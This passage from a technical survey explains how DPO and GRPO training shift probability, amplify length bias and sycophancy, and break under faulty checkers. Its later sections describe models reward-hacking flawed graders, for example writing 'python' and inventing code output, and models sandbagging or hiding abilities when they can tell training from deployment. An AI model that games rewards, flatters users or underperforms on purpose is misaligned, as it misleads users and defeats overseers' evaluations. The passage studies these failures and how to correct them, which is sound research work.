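The push for the chosen token cancels this spillover where both answers follow the same text, but in longer answers they usually don't.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO on stored pairs, the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, and several kinds of unrelated text all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen answer. The log-likelihood of those top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes. By comparison, SFT raised the log-likelihood of the chosen answers from −130 to −90. The top tokens don't form an answer that the model would write, because each is predicted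 from the preceding text of the chosen answer rather than from the earlier top tokens. But their rise shows that the model had become far more certain of its first choices, which may explain why some DPO models repeat themselves.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same effect in models that handle images and text. It attributes the effect to easy negatives and argues that the fading weight in DPO's gradient is often too weak to limit their influence.

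### Gradient entanglement

A third account looks at both pushes together. For one small DPO step, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx c\,\big(\lVert s_+ \rVert^2 - s_+ \cdot s_-\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx c\,\big(s_+ \cdot s_- - \lVert s_- \rVert^2\big)$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers and $c$ is positive. Each answer's change depends on the other's score through the product $s_+ \cdot s_-$, which they call gradient entanglement.

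| Size of $s_+ \cdot s_-$ | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | Rises | Falls |
| Between $\lVert s_+ \rVert^2$ and a larger $\lVert s_- \rVert^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Between $\lVert s_- \rVert^2$ and a larger $\lVert s_+ \rVert^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

After its first step, the one-feature example is in the second row, because the product of A's and B's scores (−1.39 and −2.39) is 3.31, which lies between the scores' squares, 1.92 and 5.70. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer's gradient was also larger in real models, which would explain why the probabilities of both answers usually fall together. The third row is dangerous too, because a developer may be relying on DPO to make the rejected answer rarer.

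The product is large when two answers share text after the point where they differ. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using several wordings for the labels. The chosen answer became more likely when the label was a single word. It became less likely when both answers continued with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", and fell further when the shared ending was longer. If "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", training raises its logit in the first context in proportion to 0.1 and lowers it in the second in proportion to 0.2. The contexts are so alike that each change affects both, so the logit falls in both.

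Yuan and colleagues thus got good results with single-word answers, while Razin and colleagues got bad ones. This is partly because they made different assumptions. Yuan and colleagues' proof assumes the model's internal state stays fixed, so raising the probability of "No" can't also raise that of related words, whereas Razin and colleagues let the state change. The starting points also differ. Most of the chosen tokens in Razin and colleagues' test already had probabilities above 0.95 after SFT, so they had almost no room to rise.

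### The same problem in GRPO

Later work also found displacement in reinforcement learning. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) updated a model once with GRPO on each of many mathematics questions, resetting it every time. On some questions the right answers barely gained likelihood, and on others they lost it, particularly with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The affected questions tended to have answers marked wrong that were nearly right, or that were right but in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes the sound steps that these answers share with the correct ones.

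This is consistent with the earlier proof that an average update on fresh samples raises the pass rate. The proof concerns the total probability of all right answers, which can rise even as the probability of a particular sampled right answer falls.

In agents that use a search engine, the problem can end training. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked GRPO runs on question answering in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. The likelihood of correct answers first stagnated and then declined slowly between about steps 60 and 120. The reward kept rising during this time, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the problem. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the right documents, so GRPO was often penalizing good searches. These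 penalties lowered the model's confidence, which made the next penalties larger.

### Repairs to the loss and the data

The simplest repair adds a likelihood term, the SFT loss on the chosen answer, as SLiC-HF and CPO do. This pushes the chosen answer's likelihood up more strongly and leaves the downward push on the rejected answer unchanged. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to summarize posts, chosen answers became more likely under every method with such a term, and less likely under plain DPO. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the fall in refusals.

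However, a higher likelihood for the chosen answer doesn't guarantee better answers. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) compared many losses on Llama-3-8B in *LSC-DPO*. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 19.2%, against 11.2% for CPO and 10.1% for SLiC-HF. CPO and SLiC-HF also drop the reference model, so the likelihood term may not be the cause of their lower scores, but preserving the chosen answer was not enough to make them competitive.

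**DPO-Positive.** This variant adds its correction only when the chosen answer has fallen below its likelihood under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta h - \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

DPO-Positive is the same as ordinary DPO when the chosen answer's likelihood is above its reference value. Below that value, the upward push on the chosen answer grows from $\beta$ to $\beta + \lambda$, relative to a downward push of $\beta$ on the rejected answer. In the one-feature example, any $\lambda$ above $0.72\beta$ would make A recover after the first step, but B would recover too. Chosen answers gained likelihood under DPO-Positive in the summarization experiment. The method also resists harmless displacement, such as a shift from one good answer to another,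 so a large $\lambda$ could slow useful learning.

**Filtering similar pairs.** Instead of changing the loss, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Running DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates more than adding a likelihood term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is practical when a model can generate more, but wasteful when people wrote or judged the answers.

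Filtering seems to conflict with using near misses, which are valuable because they isolate the feature that matters. Yuan and colleagues' analysis suggests a way to do both. Text that the two answers share before they diverge cancels out and does no harm, but text they share afterward lowers the probability of the chosen answer. Pairs that branch from the same partial solution and stay different, like those of Setlur and colleagues, should therefore be safer than pairs that differ by one word in the middle.

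To avoid pushing down answers that are already unlikely, Ren and Sutherland run SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained with SFT on only the chosen answers, winning 47% of comparisons. After both models had four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six passes, it won 67% and 54%. The method helped under both judges, but the size of the gain depended on the judge.

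### Weaker pushes against wrong answers

Two versions of REINFORCE weaken the negative gradient. The asymmetric version lowers the baseline. With a pass rate of 30%, the usual baseline gives right answers a weight of 0.7 and wrong ones −0.3, while a baseline of 0.1 changes these to 0.9 and −0.1. On fresh samples this does not change the average direction of the update, so its main use is with stored or stale answers, where a high baseline keeps lowering the probability of answers that the model no longer produces. The tapered version, TOPR, multiplies the push against a wrong answer by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling, capped at 1, so an answer that has become ten times less likely gets a tenth of the push. In the earlier comparison on stored solutions, TOPR did only slightly better than offline GRPO.

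Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each answer's push by the length of its gradient. To first order, this guarantees that the chosen answer's probability doesn't fall and the rejected one's doesn't rise. It can also stop training. In the one-feature example, training would stop after the first step, because no change to the single weight could then both raise A's probability and lower B's.

Removing the negative gradient entirely seems to go too far. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on right answers only, its average on five mathematics tests fell from 41.1 to 39.8. Their method, NTHR, estimates how much penalizing each token in a wrong answer would hurt the right answers in the same group. It then removes or reduces the penalty only on the tokens where the harm would be greatest, which are often part of correct steps.

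NTHR beat GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points across five training runs, but the largest gain, with Qwen2.5-3B, is fragile because it comes from solving five more problems on AMC and one more on AIME. On the three larger tests, the model gained 0.4 points on one and lost 1.0 and 3.1 points on the others.

For search agents, Deng and colleagues add a penalty that applies only when an answer's likelihood falls, and only to the tokens responsible. It prevented the collapse and improved average results over GRPO by 45% on a 3B model and 37% on a 7B model. Much of the improvement probably comes from preventing the collapse, so it is weak evidence that the penalty would help runs that were already stable.

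### Repairs to logits and tokens

Sharpness-aware minimization, an older technique from supervised learning, computes the gradient at a point slightly shifted from the current parameters. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, trace squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where repeated negative updates grow fastest. They prove that a shift with the right sign slows this growth. For the rejected answer, that sign is the opposite of the usual one.

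Their version shifts only the output layer, which adds almost no computation. With GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it made the chosen answers more likely, slowed the drop in the rejected answers' probability, and stopped the most confident answers from becoming even more likely. They also report consistent gains over DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The proof assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed, so it doesn't cover the changes in internal states that Razin and colleagues hold responsible.

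*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) removes common tokens from DPO's score. In one dialogue dataset, 69 token types, such as "the" and the comma, made up 55% of all answer text and 86% of the text shared by both answers in a pair. The model still reads these tokens as context, but they no longer count towards the margin between the two answers.

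A test on edited answers supports the idea that common tokens carry little preference information. A reward model agreed with human choices 67.8% of the time on full answers and 51.7% when it saw only the common tokens. Agreement was 61.4% with the common tokens deleted and 56.7% with as many tokens deleted at random. Masking the common tokens raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7% to 52.8%, and its Arena-Hard rate from 52.1% to 53.4%. It also made the gradients of chosen and rejected answers less alike, though Saini and colleagues do not present it as a general solution to entanglement.

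### Losing the rarer solutions

Concentrating probability on fewer answers can raise a model's accuracy on one attempt while lowering pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, so 64 attempts at each problem almost always include a correct answer. After training, it solves one 60% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Average accuracy has tripled to 30%, but average pass@64 has fallen to 53%.

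Pass@k on a given problem depends only on the model's total pass rate, so settling on one of several correct solutions does not lower pass@k for that problem. It falls on other problems, where the abandoned approach was the one that worked.

GRPO tends to concentrate probability on the correct solutions a model already produces most often, because it samples them more and so reinforces them more. Even the exact average update has this bias. If each answer has its own independent logit, a correct answer's logit rises in proportion to its probability, so the logit of a correct solution with probability 0.45 rises nine times as much as that of one with probability 0.05.

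Small groups add to the bias by missing rare solutions. If the pass rate is $p$ and a rare kind of right answer has probability $\tau$, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, show that a group of $N$ answers is mixed but lacks the rare kind with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N - (p-\tau)^N - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, this gives:

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
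|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning without the rare kind | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Very small groups often contain only right or only wrong answers, which provide no training signal, while large groups usually include rare right answers. Medium groups, which many developers have enough compute to use, are the riskiest. A simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them right, showed the same pattern. The total probability of right answers grew at every group size, but at medium sizes most of it went to a small subset of the right answers. In language models, groups of eight gave better single-attempt accuracy than pairs but worse pass@256.

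F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of right answers. With $\gamma = 1$, the total push on the right answers is 0.29 when one of eight answers is right, 0.25 when four are, and 0.04 when seven are. Ordinary GRPO gives 0.33, 0.50 and 0.33. Training therefore nearly stops on problems the model mostly solves, before it can eliminate the remaining alternatives.

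On Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, the new weighting raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3 with GRPO, from 69.3 to 72.5 with DAPO, and from 73.2 to 76.8 with CISPO, another GRPO variant. Single-attempt accuracy stayed level or improved, with no extra sampling. However, switching from GRPO to CISPO without the new weighting gained 9.1 points, more than the weighting added to any of the three methods.

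### Asymmetric advantages and flatter targets

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, changed the relative weight of right and wrong answers within a group. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@256 on MATH and AMC23 below the original model's. Multiplying the advantages of right answers by ten narrowed the model's choices fastest and hurt results on MATH and AIME 2025 with more than 16 attempts. Dividing them by ten improved on GRPO at every number of attempts and kept pass@256 level with the original model. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results from negative-only training.

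When Yu and colleagues raised entropy to a similar level by other means, performance fell and the outputs became repetitive, so the gain didn't come from randomness alone. But the version dominated by wrong answers could become unstable late in training, when the squeezing effect recurred and confident wrong answers displaced right ones. The final method, A-GRAE, therefore adjusts the balance as training proceeds, and moves its emphasis from easy problems to hard ones. Yu and colleagues report gains in accuracy and pass@k across seven benchmarks.

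Diverse preference learning changes the target instead. The KL penalty contains two parts, one that rewards variety and one that rewards staying close to the reference model. Giving them separate strengths, $\alpha$ for variety and $\beta$ for closeness, changes the best policy to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

With equal strengths, this is the target from DPO's derivation. If the reference model writes one good answer four times as often as another with the same reward, the ratio stays at four. With $\alpha = 2\beta$, the ratio falls to two, so the rarer answer gains on the more common one. This has the same effect as applying a temperature of 2 to the reference model's distribution over whole answers, so rare nonsense also gains unless its reward is low enough to offset the change.

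## What is learned when the judge is wrong or the model withholds good answers?

Contrastive training teaches a model whatever separates high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. If the judge favours a confident tone as well as accuracy, the model learns both. Training can go wrong even with an accurate judge. For example, training models to prefer refusals has made them refuse less. A flawed judge adds further errors, and more training can strengthen them.

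### Random errors and shared biases

Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the gap between two scores is error, so a developer who keeps the top-scoring answer selects for errors that raise the score as well as for quality. The top answer's expected error is about 0.4 standard deviations with two samples, 0.7 with four, 1.0 with eight and 1.25 with 16. Its expected quality rises by the same amounts, so extra samples still help, but the score rises twice as much as the quality.

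Given two random answers, this judge picks the better one 75% of the time. When it scores 16 answers, the one it ranks highest is better than the one it ranks lowest about 99% of the time, but the gap between their scores is still twice the real gap in quality. Methods such as ODPO, which push harder on pairs with larger gaps, use the exaggerated gap without correcting it.

If the judge's random error is replaced with an equally strong preference for length, its score is quality plus length, each measured in standard deviations. It still picks the better answer 75% of the time, but its errors no longer cancel out. In 1,000 random pairs scored by the judge with random error, the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differ by about 0.04 standard deviations, by chance. With the judge that prefers length, chosen answers are on average 0.8 standard deviations longer, and collecting more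 pairs doesn't shrink the gap. The model can easily learn to write longer answers, whereas it can't learn to make random errors favor its answers to new prompts.

### Over-optimization

In RLHF, the reward model's score can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimization. DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries, using seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

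As the policy drifted further from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. Runs with weak restraint peaked after a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO, which has a finite target margin, was less prone to the problem. A formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence from the reference model}}$$

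Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the curve's general shape is better established than the formula. Neither a model's training loss nor how accurately it ranked the pairs predicted its win rate, so developers need a separate test to know when to stop training.

Part of the cause is that stored pairs contain no information about most answers. Suppose one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy does too. The policy can do this by giving each a probability of 0.5, but also by giving almost all the probability to an unjudged answer, C, and splitting the rest equally between A and B.

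Fresh pairs let the judge reject C once the model starts writing it, which may be part of why they worked better for Kim, Yun and colleagues. But fresh sampling can't help if the judge rates C highly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes GRPO training against a model that scores reasoning steps. Rephrasing the trained model's answers removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of that gain had come from wording.

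### Length and flattery

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well an answer's length alone predicted the reward implied by DPO, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Length predicted it better in smaller models and in models that had stayed closer to the reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on simple features first.

Length control is only a partial defence, because other shortcuts remain available to the model. Adding a length penalty to DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model improved length-corrected win rates, but over-optimization remained and may have worsened. At low drift, the penalized model did worse than the ordinary one.

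Flattery is harder to measure. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that two forms of it grew while a 52-billion-parameter model trained against a preference model, and a third showed no clear trend. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this happens. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with a false belief, and $p'$ the share under the best policy from DPO's derivation. Then

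$$p' - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the average among correcting ones, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. If 30% of answers agree, agreement earns 0.2 more reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the share rises to 76%. If only 1% agree at the start, it rises to 7%.

With weak optimization, the group of answers with the higher average reward gains share. With strong optimization, a few very high scores can reverse this. Suppose correcting answers all score 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the rest score 0.8. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and with weak optimization ($\beta = 1$) their share falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With stronger optimization ($\beta = 0.2$), it rises to 71%. Picking the best of $N$ samples has a similar effect, because a larger $N$ favours the group with the top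 scores.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward itself to the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement when the average log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one is positive. The reward can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.28.

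An experiment tested how common the problem is by having public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of samples made agreement more common, and on the others it made agreement rarer. These results support the theory's prediction about the direction of the change, though the experiment selected among finished answers instead of training a new model.

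Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in such answers is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, which in the first example equals the 0.2 advantage. They didn't test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced flattery in best-of-$N$ selection. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the model could learn to exploit that detector's errors as well.

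### Faulty automatic checkers

Suppose a checker accepts a fraction $t$ of right answers and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, at random. Right answers receive an average reward of $t$ and wrong ones $f$. Subtracting the group's average leaves only the difference $J = t - f$ between them. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a simplified model of GRPO, accuracy rises if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and falls if it is negative. In this model, any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect checker. In the paper's programming experiments, accuracy also changed direction at $J = 0$.

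Real training runs end before they reach the eventual outcome. Gupta and Joshi report final scores in these experiments of 20.8 with a perfect checker, 16.0 at $J = 0.3$ when most of the checker's errors were rejecting right answers, and 14.6 at the same $J$ when most were accepting wrong ones.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested checker errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals and broke the checker in different ways. The table gives accuracy on one attempt.

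| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

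"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because the models wrote different things after them. After "Certainly", the models mostly reasoned as before, so they kept much of their skill, but the reward put little pressure on them to improve. After "python", they wrote code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often a phrase appeared before training and on whether answers containing it tended to be right. When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it, probably because honest attempts soon earned more reward.

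The judge's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well training worked. A judge that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it gave worse results because it pushed every estimate in one direction. Rejecting right answers did less harm than accepting wrong ones. Even when the judge rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered.

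Wrong answer keys cause a different problem when their mistakes match the model's own. If the key lists 75 as the answer to "What is 47 + 38?", GRPO reinforces an error the model already makes 36% of the time. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier work had reported good results from training on supposedly wrong labels that the same model had generated, but at least 16% of those labels were correct. When Zhu and Kang removed the correct ones and trained on the rest, the model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than it did with correct labels, and no better than when answers were rewarded only for their format. Random labels did even more harm, although they should rarely match anything the model writes.

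A model that grades itself by majority vote faces the same risk. With enough samples of the addition problem, 75 would win the vote, because 85 has a probability of only 0.30. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the accuracy of majority-vote rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. When shown 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could supply the rest for 54.6% of them, which suggests that the problems were in its training data. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of Qwen's gain unsettled. They also note that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model, so findings about tolerance to bad rewards may not apply to other models.

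### More cautious losses and better judges

A simple noise-robust version of DPO assumes that raters reversed a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels and averages the loss over both possible verdicts. The weight in the gradient changes from $\sigma(-\beta h)$ to

$$\sigma(-\beta h) - \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training widens the margin only up to $h = 22$ and narrows it beyond that. This limits the damage from random labeling mistakes, but it doesn't remove a preference for length that most of the labels share.

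In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) predict comparisons with a preference model and use the recorded verdicts to correct the predictions, weighting each answer by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the reference policy. With enough data, their estimate of how often people would prefer the new policy's answers is right if either the preference model or the reference policy is right. They report better performance than existing methods. But the method estimates what raters prefer, so it would reproduce any bias they share.

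In reinforcement learning, researchers have tried correcting the update for known error rates. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cover, the checker rejected right answers in certain formats, and a correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the same method gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels even with the true error rates, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

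Better checkers help, but less than one would expect from their accuracy. Having a small model recheck rejected answers added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. Another checker was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but added only 0.8 points.

Language-model judges need protection against answers that trick them. One model trained against an easily fooled judge wrote "Thought Process:" as 94% of its outputs. In another experiment, fine-tuning the judge on short texts known to fool it cut average false acceptances per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen without the fine-tuning. A new search still found texts that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. Judges that reason before scoring didn't solve the problem either, because the trained model learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

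If a perfect checker exists, using it occasionally is more dependable. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, runs that had stalled mostly recovered. They had to use it at every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

### Recovering hidden abilities

Even a perfect judge can score only the answers it receives. If a model can solve a problem but never outputs a solution, all its samples fail and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. In Rad and colleagues' equations, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

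In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested when training can recover an ability that a model withholds. They fine-tuned models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without using the password.

One method, expert iteration, repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning for 50 rounds. In each round, the model answered 640 problems once and trained on the best 64 answers. The other method, iterated DPO, ran for 12 rounds, and in each the model gave two answers to each of 1,100 problems. Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs, but only when the imitated model was sometimes right. They worked much less well on competition mathematics, where the imitated model was very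 poor, and failed when the locked model imitated random tokens.

At a pass rate of 1%, the 640 attempts in a round of expert iteration give about six right answers. These make up 10% of the training set, ten times their share of the attempts, so the next round starts from a better model. At the same pass rate, iterated DPO gets about 22 usable pairs from its 1,100 problems. At a pass rate of 0.001%, expert iteration has a 0.6% chance of finding even one right answer in a round.

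A good demonstration from outside the model can supply that first right answer. On tasks with long answers, SFT on one demonstration often recovered most of the ability, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that adding demonstrations of middling quality often helped reinforcement learning succeed with fewer samples.

Later work supports the value of demonstrations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models to sandbag, or hide their ability, on certain tests, and another team tried to identify those models. A single correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but demonstrations from other tests did not. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so a jump in performance doesn't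 prove that a model was sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still treats SFT on a few correct demonstrations as a strong baseline.

Demonstrations are harder to obtain when the model is more capable than its supervisors. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tests this case in mathematics, science and programming, and reports that SFT followed by reinforcement learning reliably recovers hidden performance. According to the summary from MATS, a research training programme, reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the weak judge, and SFT alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model.

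More generally, a model could limit what it learns in training through the answers it samples, so recovery also depends on whether the model can tell that it is in training. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* gives figures for a very weak supervisor. When the model couldn't tell training from deployment, the combined method recovered 88% of its ability in mathematics and 99% in science. When it could, recovery fell to 36% and 60%. In all these experiments, researchers had trained the models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities hidden this way may be easier to recover than ones a model withholds on its own.
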